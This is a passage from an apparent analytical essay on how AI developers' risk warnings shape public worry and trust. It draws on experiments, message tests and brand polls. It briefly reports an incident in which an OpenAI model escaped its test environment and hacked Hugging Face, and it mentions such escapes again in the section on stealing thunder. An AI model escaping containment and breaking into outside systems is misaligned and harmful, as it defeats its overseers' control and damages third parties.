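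The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, and Hoes and Gilardi found the same result when they repeated the experiment. The effect was weaker on the ten-point scale, where the shift covered about 3% of the scale's range, compared with 6% on the five-point scale, and was not statistically significant after the correction. Hoes and Gilardi also realised after the first study that the capability question, which showed the clearest effect, might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be.

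Participants in the third study thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and that existential harm was less likely. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally. Human extinction seems much worse than bias or misinformation, so perhaps many participants were not picturing anything as severe as extinction.

### What a quarter of a point means

The shift of 0.25 is an average across people who answered in whole numbers. In the simplest case, one person in four answered one point higher than they otherwise would have, and the other three answered as before. The average would be the same if one person in eight moved up two points, or if 40% moved up a point and 15% moved down a point. The experiment cannot distinguish between these cases because each person saw only one set of headlines, and we don't know how they would have answered after seeing a different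 set.

Newspapers usually report the share of people who are worried, so it helps to convert the shift into percentage points. Suppose a pollster counts answers of 4 and 5 as "worried", and people start out spread evenly over the five answers, so that 40% are worried. Those who already answer 5 can go no higher, so about 31% of the rest must move up a point to raise the average by 0.25 (0.25/0.8). The newly worried are the 31% of people at 3 who move to 4. They make up about 6% of the whole sample, so the share who are worried would rise from 40% to 46%. If more people had started at 3, the same shift in the average would raise that share by more.

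Researchers also compare a shift with the ordinary spread of opinion, by dividing the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation of the answers:

d = (M₁ − M₀) / s

Here M₁ is the average among people who read the headlines, M₀ is the average in the control group and s is the standard deviation. If s is 1.25, which is a guess but typical for a five-point question, then d is 0.2, conventionally considered a small effect. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the headlines would be more alarmed than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the headlines had no effect.

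Reading five headlines about extinction does not make a calm person frightened. But the headlines take only a minute or two to read, and a 6-point rise in a national poll would be large enough to make the news.

### Extinction and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test what they call the distraction hypothesis. Critics of existential warnings, including Alex Hanna and Emily Bender in a 2023 article in *Scientific American*, argue that talk of future catastrophe distracts from the harm AI does now. They add that this suits technology companies. A company that makes biased software today may prefer to debate what some other system might do in ten years. AlgorithmWatch made a similar charge, that existential risk was the AI industry's most successful strategy.

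If the distraction hypothesis were true, people who had read about extinction should have rated immediate harms as less serious than the control group did. Six of the table's seven estimates for immediate harms are increases, including the only one that is clearly distinguishable from chance after the correction. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second study, which just misses the usual significance threshold with an adjusted p of 0.051. Supporters of the hypothesis could fairly cite this result, but in the third study, which had more participants, ratings on the same question rose slightly.

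There is good evidence that individuals do not trade one worry for another. The hypothesis could still hold for newspapers and parliaments, because they have limited space and time, whereas participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study could rate every harm highly. A committee that discusses superintelligence, for example, has less time for biased hiring software. The study measured public concern, so finding out whether one issue crowds out another in a legislature would require studying its agenda.

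The result only partly helps Amodei, and all the figures in the table are compatible with Baker's view. It indicates that existential warnings don't distract people from present harms, but if people keep their old worries when they gain a new one, the warnings increase their total worry.

### Hopeful and frightening texts compared

Baker wanted developers to say more about benefits, so it matters whether hopeful messages move people as much as alarming ones.

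An early American experiment found that messages about AI's risks and benefits had little effect on people's opinions. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021) tested the two frames that Brewer and colleagues looked for in the news, "social progress" and "Pandora's box", each in a single sentence. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who saw no frame, 59% among those who read that AI could improve lives and 55% among those who read that it could end humanity. Some participants also saw pictures, including menacing AIs from films, but these did not change their opinions.

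Longer texts have larger effects. In a May 2024 experiment with 3,165 Americans, one group read a 426-word mock news article on how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. Another group read an article of about the same length on how AI would damage these same areas. It said, for example, that pupils might stop learning to write and spend more time with devices than with teachers. A control group read only a short definition of AI.

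On a seven-point scale, the hopeful article raised people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.40 and the frightening one lowered them by 0.80. Belief that AI's benefits outweigh its risks rose by 0.24 after the hopeful article and fell by 0.67 after the frightening one. (The published text gives the same two figures for support for AI's development, which may be an error.) The frightening article also made people slightly more supportive of federal regulation and less confident that science solves more problems than it creates. The hopeful article changed neither opinion.

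A problem with the control group weakens the evidence that fear is two or three times as persuasive as hope. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. This removed impatient people from the two groups of readers but not from the control group, which had no article to read. If impatient people like AI more than average, removing them would lower the scores of both groups of readers, which would exaggerate the frightening article's effect and understate the hopeful one's. If it lowered both scores by 0.2 points, for example, the true effects on people's expectations would be 0.6 points up for the hopeful article and 0.6 points down for the frightening one. The gap of 1.2 points between the two articles is more trustworthy, because the same rule applied to both groups of readers.

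A larger experiment also found the imbalance, at least on jobs. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced three-paragraph statement by a fictitious politician, except for a control group that read none. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity, new jobs, and policies to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain, combined the hopes and fears of the other two, and promised both kinds of policy. The table shows the effects in percentage points, compared with the control group.

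| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | no clear change |

The pessimistic statement raised concern about jobs four times as much as the optimistic one lowered it. But the optimistic statement also made people 8.3 points more likely to argue for leaving AI to the market. It seems to have given people reasons to like AI without removing many of their reasons to fear it.

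The balanced statement is the most relevant to the dispute between Baker and Amodei. People who read both sides became more concerned about jobs and more eager for politicians to step in, though less so than people who read only the pessimistic side. If the effects of the optimistic and pessimistic statements had averaged out, the effect on demand for intervention would have been about 2 points. It was 4, though the difference could be due to chance. A developer could therefore give danger and benefit equal time, as Amodei says he does, and still leave the audience more worried than before.

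The statements mostly influenced people who disagreed with them. The optimistic one reduced concern about job losses only among people who had been pessimistic beforehand, while the pessimistic one mostly affected optimists. This should give hopeful messages an advantage, because pessimists outnumbered optimists 37% to 11% in the control group. Half a year before Amodei gave his forecast to Axios, two-thirds of the control group already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

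Neither experiment tested whether one kind of benefit message works better than another. Teneo, a consultancy that advises company executives, tested this in Britain in 2026 in a randomised experiment with 2,004 adults. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) reports that, across age groups and political divides, practical promises about the National Health Service, such as shorter waiting times, were more persuasive than dramatic visions of a transformed society. A consultancy has an interest in showing that wording can persuade people, but no obvious reason to prefer waiting times to grand visions. The result supports Baker's preference for concrete benefits and suggests that "AI will cure cancer" is a weak message even among people who believe it.

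### Which dangers make people want to act

Worry about AI will not stop a data centre unless people act on it, so campaigners have tested which messages make people willing to act. In two such tests, messages about extinction ranked last.

The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI regulation, surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, whereas they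 might call all 18 important if they rated each one separately.

Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. The three messages about children did about equally well, so the subject seems to matter more than the wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

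The method ranks messages against each other and has no control group, so it cannot show whether any of them made people more willing to act than no message would have. Even if all 18 messages were powerful, one would still rank last, so the ranking is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about existential risk change beliefs. Picking a message in a survey also doesn't commit anyone to act. In the foundation's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely thought of politics as the answer, and they often considered retraining their own responsibility.

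Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why messages about extinction did poorly. The first is terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing view of the world and push the reminder away. The second is exponential growth bias, people's tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling, which makes a story about AI rapidly improving itself feel unrealistic. The third is the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to their own lives. Most parents can imagine losing a child more easily than an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced.

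All three are plausible, but Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence for any of them for AI. The evidence from other experiments is mixed. Existential headlines raised Hoes and Gilardi's ratings, which should not have happened if people simply pushed warnings of death away, though people might accept a warning and then avoid thinking about it. An experiment by Anelli and others, cited by Battiston and colleagues, fits the self-reference effect. Workers watched a video of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation, and this affected their support for restricting the technology. But the statements that Battiston and colleagues tested made no significant difference to how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs, so those participants were apparently worried about society rather than themselves.

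*The Day After*, a successful film about nuclear war shown on American television in 1983, is another awkward case because it affected public opinion even though few viewers had any experience of nuclear weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions had lived through the bombing of other cities. If they are right, the weakness of extinction warnings may be temporary, because a serious AI accident would give people something to picture.

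Describing a specific victim can also make a danger easier to picture. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an experiment that compared several stories about harm from AI. The most compelling was about one identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was also the only invented story, since the others came from news reports.

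### The British test and Andrew Ng's objection

In March 2026 the British research group Social Change Lab published a similar but randomised test. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, summarises the results. The group had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. On an index of willingness, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

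The environmental text's score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers scored each message relative to the most effective one. If so, the extinction text's score of 14 means that it had about a seventh of the environmental text's effect, not that 14% of people would act. The scores would then not show how large the effects were. If the environmental text raised willingness by 14 percentage points, the extinction text would have raised it by 2, but if the environmental text raised it by only 3 points, hardly any of the messages would have had much effect.

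People were also most concerned about one harm from AI and most willing to act on another. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) report that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern in Social Change Lab's research, and infer that it is the most likely to set off protests. But environmental harm ranked highest on the index of willingness to act. This may be because people can object to a data centre at a council meeting but have no obvious place to object to a drone. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, and it is easier to be angry with a local company that raises electricity bills than with a hypothetical machine.

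The essay supports this with a comparison from the same period. About 300 people joined a London protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns about extinction risk, while a petition against one proposed data centre in Pennsylvania gathered more than 1,800 signatures. This is weaker evidence than the trial, because signing a petition takes much less time than joining a protest.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of the online school DeepLearning.AI, drew a different lesson from what is almost certainly the same trial. In his letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he wrote that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find messages that will turn people against AI. He thinks these groups dropped the extinction message because it had failed, and that people should now expect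 a flood of messages about warfare and the environment.

Ng is right about the purpose of the research. Social Change Lab's director had asked donors for $52,750 to fund it, and *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Manifund page with his request, promises evidence that "AI safety campaigners/advocates and funders can use immediately". But the campaigners' motives make the ranking more credible, if anything, because many people in AI safety care most about extinction and would have liked it to rank first. Supporters of AI also test messages, as Teneo did in the same spring.

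The British ranking gives only mixed support to the claim that developers frightened the public. Environmental harm, the danger that most moved people to act, is not among the developers' main warnings. Their forecasts of job losses came first in the Seismic Foundation's test but had a middling score in Britain. If any of the developers' warnings alarmed people, it was more likely the one about "a white-collar bloodbath" than the one about the end of humanity.

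Campaigners have since tried to combine the dangers in one message. In July and August 2026, Engagious, an American research firm, held dial tests with groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Participants in a dial test turn a dial up or down as they listen to show which words they like. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then turning to the July incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and only then to future catastrophe. Engagious found that this order appealed to both sexes and both ideologies. The tests had no control group, so the finding is only suggestive, but it fits Trippenbach and colleagues' account, because the break-in gives listeners a real event to think of when they hear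 that AI might escape human control.

### From a survey to years of headlines

Most of these experiments measured people's opinions within minutes of the message. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their participants again about two months later. By then, the people who had read different statements no longer differed detectably in whether they wanted politicians to intervene or in which policies they preferred.

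That is evidence against a large lasting effect, but it doesn't rule out a small one. If the 2,991 people were spread evenly over the four groups, each group had about 750 members, and the margin of error on a difference between two groups was about 5 percentage points. The pessimistic statement had originally raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points. If half of that effect had lasted, the follow-up would probably have missed it. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump won the American election and the German government collapsed, which may have made people forget a politician's statement about robots.

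Even the immediate effects may be larger than those a real speech would produce. Battiston and colleagues did not let participants continue until they had correctly answered questions about the statement, and more than 40% made at least one mistake.

Repetition works in the other direction, but its effects don't simply add up. If each set of five headlines about existential risk added another 0.25 points, sixteen sets would move a person from the lowest to the highest answer on a five-point scale, yet many people have seen far more headlines than that and remain calm. Later warnings presumably add less than earlier ones, but they may also keep an effect from fading. Testing this would require an experiment that sends people messages over months.

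Changing an opinion in a survey is also very different from taking political action. About 43% of Battiston and colleagues' participants said they would sign one of three petitions about AI and automation, but only about 3% did so on the petition website. In the British trial, more than a quarter signed a real petition for AI regulation. The difference is probably due largely to how easy the researchers made it to sign, so neither figure is a good guide to how many people a warning would mobilise outside a survey. The pessimistic statement did not make people noticeably more willing to sign anything.

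The experiments with the clearest effect sizes are from 2024, before participants could have heard Amodei's forecast about office jobs, the news of the Hugging Face break-in or Coxon's resignation. People may find a warning more believable now that they can connect it with real events, or they may learn nothing new from it. All the samples came from a handful of rich countries, and most came from online panels, whose members had agreed to answer questions on a screen.

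No experiment described here compared the same warning from different speakers. Battiston and colleagues invented their politician so that participants would not react to a leader they already knew. When Amodei or Altman gives a warning, people also react to who he is. A forecast of mass unemployment might frighten them more if the speaker has seen the next model, and less if they suspect him of advertising it. The experiments measured beliefs about AI, so they also do not show how such a forecast affects trust in the company that makes it.

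## Whether admitting danger costs or earns a company trust

A warning about a product can affect people's trust in the product and their trust in the company that makes it differently. A mechanic who tells customers that his cheapest brake pads wear out quickly will sell fewer of them, but those customers may believe him the next time he recommends something. Baker mainly complains that Amodei damages trust in the product. Amodei's reply, that people have distrusted companies for decades, is about trust in the company.

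### How a warning could lower or raise trust

One theory is that naming a danger fixes it in people's minds. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, takes the idea from the linguist George Lakoff's 2004 book *Don't Think of an Elephant*. People told not to think of an elephant have to picture one first. If warnings work the same way, "our AI is safe" and "AI could be dangerous" do much the same damage, because both make listeners think of danger whether or not they believe the speaker.

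A rival theory holds that people discount what a seller says in his own favour, so they may give more weight to a statement that seems to go against his interests. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave readers a convicted criminal's opinions about the courts. He persuaded few readers when he argued that prosecutors should have less power, but he was persuasive when he argued that they should have more. A company that calls its own product dangerous should gain credibility in the same way, provided listeners think the admission hurts it.

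That condition matters a great deal, as Bayes' rule shows. Let h be the probability that an honest company would issue a warning, and s the probability that a purely selfish one would. A listener who hears the warning should then update her odds that the company is honest:

odds afterwards = odds before × h/s

Suppose a listener thinks a company is equally likely to be honest or selfish, and that an honest company would have a 60% chance of issuing the warning. If she believes that warnings hurt sales, and gives a selfish company only a 20% chance of issuing it, the warning raises her confidence in the company's honesty from 50% to 75%. If she believes that warnings attract investors, and puts the selfish company's chance at 80%, her confidence falls to 43%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same warning can raise one listener's trust and lower another's.

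### Experiments on admitting drawbacks

Psychologists have long compared one-sided messages with *two-sided* ones, in which the speaker states the drawbacks of the thing promoted as well as its merits. In a 1999 meta-analysis, Daniel O'Keefe found that two-sided messages were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided ones when the speaker refuted the objections raised. When the speaker left the objections unanswered, two-sided messages were on average less persuasive, although in advertising they did make the advertiser more believable. An AI developer that warns of extinction usually can't refute the objection, because by its own account nobody has solved the problem yet.

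Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, tested fuller disclosure in Britain. They took official texts arguing for COVID-19 vaccines and for a new nuclear power station, and rewrote each to give risks as well as benefits, state the uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and correct likely misunderstandings. The vaccine experiment compared the two versions among 1,959 unvaccinated adults in April 2021, and the nuclear experiment had 1,034 participants. Participants were not told who had written the text. The table shows average ratings on a seven-point scale.

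| Trust in | Persuasive text | Balanced text | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine information | 5.28 | 5.39 | 0.08 |
| Its producers | 5.16 | 5.28 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear information | 4.70 | 4.92 | 0.17 |
| Its producers | 4.35 | 4.63 | 0.20 |

Only the two nuclear differences are statistically significant, and both are small. The results probably differed because most participants in the vaccine experiment already thought well of vaccines, while opinion on nuclear power was more evenly divided. In both experiments, people who started out sceptical trusted the balanced text more. It made little difference to those who already approved, except that the keenest supporters of vaccines, about 14% of that sample, trusted the persuasive version slightly more.

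But people who read the persuasive nuclear text supported the power station more strongly than those who read the balanced one, even though they found the text's producers less trustworthy. Kerr and colleagues did not measure support beforehand, so the persuasive text may have raised it, or the balanced one may have lowered it. In the vaccine experiment, the two groups were equally willing to be vaccinated.

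Michael Bang Petersen and three colleagues at Aarhus University found the same split with more than 13,000 Danes and Americans. Openness about a vaccine's negative features "decreases acceptance but increases trust", according to the title of their 2021 paper, which is cited in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to accept the vaccine, and it lowered their trust in the health authorities.

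So warnings could reduce support for AI, as Baker says, and still earn a developer some trust. The comparison is limited, though, because the vaccine and nuclear texts came from public bodies or unnamed authors, while AI developers are companies that sell the product they are warning about. Also, a side effect such as a sore arm is a small drawback of a useful product, while extinction would outweigh any benefit.

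### Uncertainty and bad news

Developers' warnings are also forecasts, and nobody knows how likely the disaster is. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a source admits such doubt. In spring 2020 they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. One group also read that the true figure could be between 10% and 34%. Another read only that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

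The range slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in the people who produced it. The vague sentence lowered both kinds of trust. The result for the range agrees with an earlier paper, *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which found in a set of experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, that stating uncertainty in numbers did little harm to trust.

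This may not favour Hubinger over an executive who says only that things could go quite wrong. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but that is a personal judgement, whereas the hospital figure came from data on real patients. A source that admits its evidence is weak loses trust. According to *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, people trusted a claim about eye protection less when they read that the evidence behind it was of low quality, and they were less willing to wear any.

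An average effect near zero can also occur when some people gain trust and others lose it. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a study by Branden Johnson in which about a third of participants thought a government agency less competent because it gave a range of possible risks. In Johnson's later work, between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

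The timing of an admission also matters. Trial lawyers who expect the other side to reveal something damaging often reveal it first, a tactic known as "stealing thunder". In mock trials that Kipling Williams and colleagues reported in 1993, this did less harm to the lawyer's case than letting the opponent reveal it. A developer does much the same when it reports, before a journalist finds out, that a model has escaped a test environment. The comparison fits a forecast of extinction less well, because the forecast isn't a secret that would otherwise come out.

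In 2003 Williams and two other colleagues found that the tactic stopped working when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the early admission was a trick to win their sympathy. Sacks similarly tells the public that Anthropic spreads fear to get the rules it wants.

Leaving out risks can also make people suspicious. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that statements by scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of those felt that the statements had left out key information, including harms. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because it relies on people's own accounts of what changed their minds and includes only doubters. But it suggests that some of the people Baker wants to win over would notice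 if developers stopped mentioning the risks.

### Warnings about AI products

Few researchers have tested how warnings about AI affect trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this for chatbots that answer health questions. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran an experiment with 500 American adults. A control group of 116 saw only the usual small disclaimer, "AI can make mistakes". The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing one risk with an example. On one card, a user says that she and her partner are thinking about starting a family, and the chatbot assumes that the partner is her husband.

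Everyone then watched the same five conversations between a user and a chatbot, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness, and answered 11 questions about trust. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 in the control group and 2.73 among those who had read the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations (d = −0.45). That is more than twice the largest effect in the vaccine and nuclear experiments. If trust scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the cards would trust chatbots less than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 62% of the time.

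Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks (d = −0.26). Explaining why chatbots go wrong may have lowered it slightly further, but the difference was not statistically significant. The cards made people less willing to choose a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions and for help living with an impairment. They had no clear effect on that choice for emotional companionship, where people preferred the chatbot whatever they had read.

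Zhou and colleagues had also expected the cards to make people more confident in deciding when to rely on a chatbot. Confidence was 3.97 in the control group and 3.85 among those who read the cards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among people who already knew more about AI, those who read the cards were more confident. Trust fell most among people who knew less, who without the cards had trusted chatbots more than the others did. The warning may have corrected their excessive trust, in which case a company would have little reason to complain about losing it.

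The experiment measured trust in "AI assistants like ChatGPT", not in OpenAI. Trust also fell on the group of questions about whether such assistants are honest and care about the user's well-being, which some people may have answered with OpenAI in mind. But the warning came from a research website, so no company could have earned credit for giving it.

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) compared good news and bad news from the same speaker, an AI. They showed 2,004 people mock search results on one of four disputed health topics, some with an AI-written summary that emphasised benefits and some with one that emphasised harms. Compared with a page without a summary, the benefit summary moved attitudes in its direction by 0.25 standard deviations and the harm summary by 0.27. Only the harm summary clearly changed which policies people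 supported, though the difference between the two summaries' effects on policy support could be due to chance.

None of the topics was AI, but two results bear on trust in a speaker. Participants found summaries that stressed harms more useful than summaries that stressed benefits. The benefit summaries changed attitudes only among people who already trusted AI a fair amount, while the effect of the harm summaries on attitudes did not depend on trust. If the same holds for company executives, a developer whom people distrust will influence attitudes less by talking about benefits than by talking about dangers, and Baker's advice would work best for companies that need it least because people already trust them.

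An experiment could settle much of this by giving randomly assigned groups the same warning about AI from different speakers, such as Amodei, Zuckerberg or a university scientist. Half of each group would also read a critic's claim that such warnings are a sales technique. The researchers would then ask everyone how much they trusted chatbots, the speaker's company and its competitors. Without such a study, researchers have to rely on polls and on evidence about vaccines and power stations to infer how a developer's warning affects its reputation.

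### Airlines and the burning house

Critics of Amodei's messaging point to the airlines, which sell a product that frightens many people and hardly ever mention danger. Gioino cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, large bodies of water, night flying or maintenance work in advertisements, because each might make a reader think of a crash. In the 1980s, when hijackers and bombers were threatening transatlantic flights, Pan Am broke with this tradition and stressed how safe and secure it was. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. According to Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, the disaster finally convinced the whole industry to stop using the word "safe".

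Pan Am is an odd example to hold against Amodei, because the airline told passengers there was little to fear, rather than warning them of a danger, and it turned out to be wrong. To avoid Pan Am's mistake, a developer would be careful about promising that its models are safe, but it could still admit that they might not be. Gioino's objection applies better to Anthropic's habit of presenting itself as the safest company.

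The airlines could also keep quiet about the danger because other people were dealing with it. American law has required the federal government to license pilots and certify aircraft since 1926. Government investigators publish the causes of crashes, and over the decades fatal accidents became much rarer. Passengers could judge the risk from that record without relying on the advertising. The airlines also didn't stop talking about danger altogether. Regulators make them explain the emergency exits before every flight, when the information is useful, and many airlines present this briefing as a short film or a song.

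AI has no comparable record. The most powerful models are new, the worst of the predicted accidents have not happened, and the rules are much looser. If an airline in 1935 left storms out of its posters, a government inspector still checked its aeroplanes. A developer that kept quiet about what its models might do could deprive regulators and the public of information that few people outside the company have. The airline comparison is a reasonable argument for leaving danger out of television advertisements, but not out of Senate testimony. Even for advertisements the evidence is thin, since nobody knows how many people flew because the advertisements left out danger and how many because planes crashed less often.

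Anthropic raised the dangers of AI in a television advertisement, "There's hope in hard questions." It opens on a burning house, then shows facial recognition software scanning a crowd, a person sleeping on a city street and rows of tombstones. A voice asks questions such as "Can AI be trusted?" Altman wrote that he had thought the advertisement was satire. Gioino thinks ordinary viewers remembered the idea that all AI companies, including Anthropic, were bringing about a dystopia, rather than Anthropic's honesty.

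She may be right, but she offers no measurements of what viewers thought, and Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor. O'Keefe's findings give a better reason to doubt the advertisement. As she describes it, it raises frightening objections and answers none of them, and two-sided messages of that kind tend to persuade less. It could still have made Anthropic seem more honest if it followed the pattern for advertising. A version that spent half its time on what the company does about these dangers would be a fairer test of candour.

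### Whom Americans trust

If candour about danger earned a company much trust, polls should show some sign of it by now, at least for the companies that have warned the most. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) describes a Morning Consult poll of 1,048 American adults taken on 6 May 2026, after three years of extinction warnings. Only 12% agreed that AI companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, and 13% agreed that the companies are upfront about their products' limitations and risks. A third, more than twice as many, said that the companies dismiss or play down legitimate concerns.

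These shares don't mean that 87% of Americans think the companies are dishonest, because only 31% agreed with even the most popular compliment, that the companies make information easier to find. Still, strikingly few people noticed any candour. Perhaps the companies have been frank about the wrong dangers, since a person who worries about her data will not think a company candid for talking about extinction. In the same poll, 39% agreed that people have used AI products to spread misinformation and 33% that the companies collect and misuse personal data, while 20% saw a real risk of AI ending civilisation.

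AI companies are unpopular, but some other institutions and industries are more so. Morning Consult measured trust in institutions to use AI responsibly by subtracting the share of people who distrust each one from the share who trust it. AI companies scored −14, large technology companies −18 and the federal government −28. In Britain, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most people view AI firms negatively, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

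Morning Consult also asks every day whether people trust particular brands to do the right thing. The table gives Laughlin's figures for March and April 2026. The fifth column, calculated from the others, excludes people with no opinion. The last column shows the change in trust minus distrust, in percentage points, from April 2025 to April 2026.

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Trust among those with an opinion | Change in a year |
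|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% | +6.0 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | 70% | −0.6 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% | +1.4 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% | −2.2 |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% | −5.0 |

Public trust in a company does not track how much it warns about AI. Google and Meta have been more optimistic than Anthropic and OpenAI, yet Google's brand ranks highest in the table and Meta's lowest. Anthropic has issued some of the gravest warnings, and its brand has gained slightly. People also know Google for its search engine and Meta for its troubles with social media, and these associations could easily outweigh anything an executive says about AI.

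In May 2026, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th in a reputation ranking of 100 highly visible companies that the Harris Poll carried out for Axios (Axios, 2026). Republicans rated OpenAI 12 points higher than Democrats did, while the gap for Anthropic was one point. Anthropic's candour about danger may have helped its reputation, but so may its refusal that year to lift safeguards that stop the government from using its models for domestic mass surveillance or for developing autonomous weapons. The refusal infuriated the Trump administration, and people may have admired it more than the company's warnings. The Washington Times (2026) notes that the ranking included Anthropic for the first time, so there is no score from before the dispute.

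A third poll suggests the opposite. In August 2026, CNBC and Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine technology executives to act responsibly on AI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted at 35%, followed by Altman at 31%, Elon Musk at 30% and Zuckerberg at 29%, according to TechSpot. Alex Karp, who runs the data analysis company Palantir, came last, with 81% saying they did not trust him (Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*). Amodei did worse than Altman. More than three in four respondents distrusted him, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026).

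The poll is weak evidence that Amodei's warnings cost him the trust of young people. For several of the executives, the two answers add up to 100%, which suggests that respondents could not say they had never heard of the person. Many probably hadn't heard of Amodei. An undated YouGov rating found that only 46% of Americans had heard of Altman, who is better known, and nearly three-quarters had no opinion of Anthropic in Morning Consult's survey. Young people have good reason to say they don't trust a chief executive they don't know. Anthropic's high place in the Harris ranking is also weak evidence about the effect of the warnings.

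### The suspected motives

A warning loses credibility if people think it serves the speaker. Critics have suggested that AI companies' warnings might advertise the product's power, distract people from the harm AI does now, or help the companies achieve regulatory capture. Alexander (2026) describes and rejects all three claims in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He thinks the last, made by Sacks, is the most popular.

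Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls all three stories "clearly false" and offers three arguments. The first is that AI experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried as those inside them, and that some employees have given up large sums to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

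Alexander's second argument is that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013, Amodei discussed how to deal with dangerous AI in a debate that survives in a 62-page record. He did not work in technology at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he hired a public-interest lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent an arms race. A *New Yorker* article that Alexander quotes says OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win, so Brockman apparently saw no commercial advantage in it.

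This is strong evidence that Amodei believes what he says, but weaker evidence about why his company says it so publicly, since sincere warnings can also be good for business. People who think AI will be immensely powerful are more likely than others both to fear it and to found a company to build it, and investors who share that belief are more likely to fund them.

The third argument is that the plots would be "incredibly dumb". Warnings have certainly given arguments to the industry's opponents, including Senator Sanders. But companies sometimes adopt foolish strategies, so the foolishness of a plot makes it less likely but doesn't rule it out.

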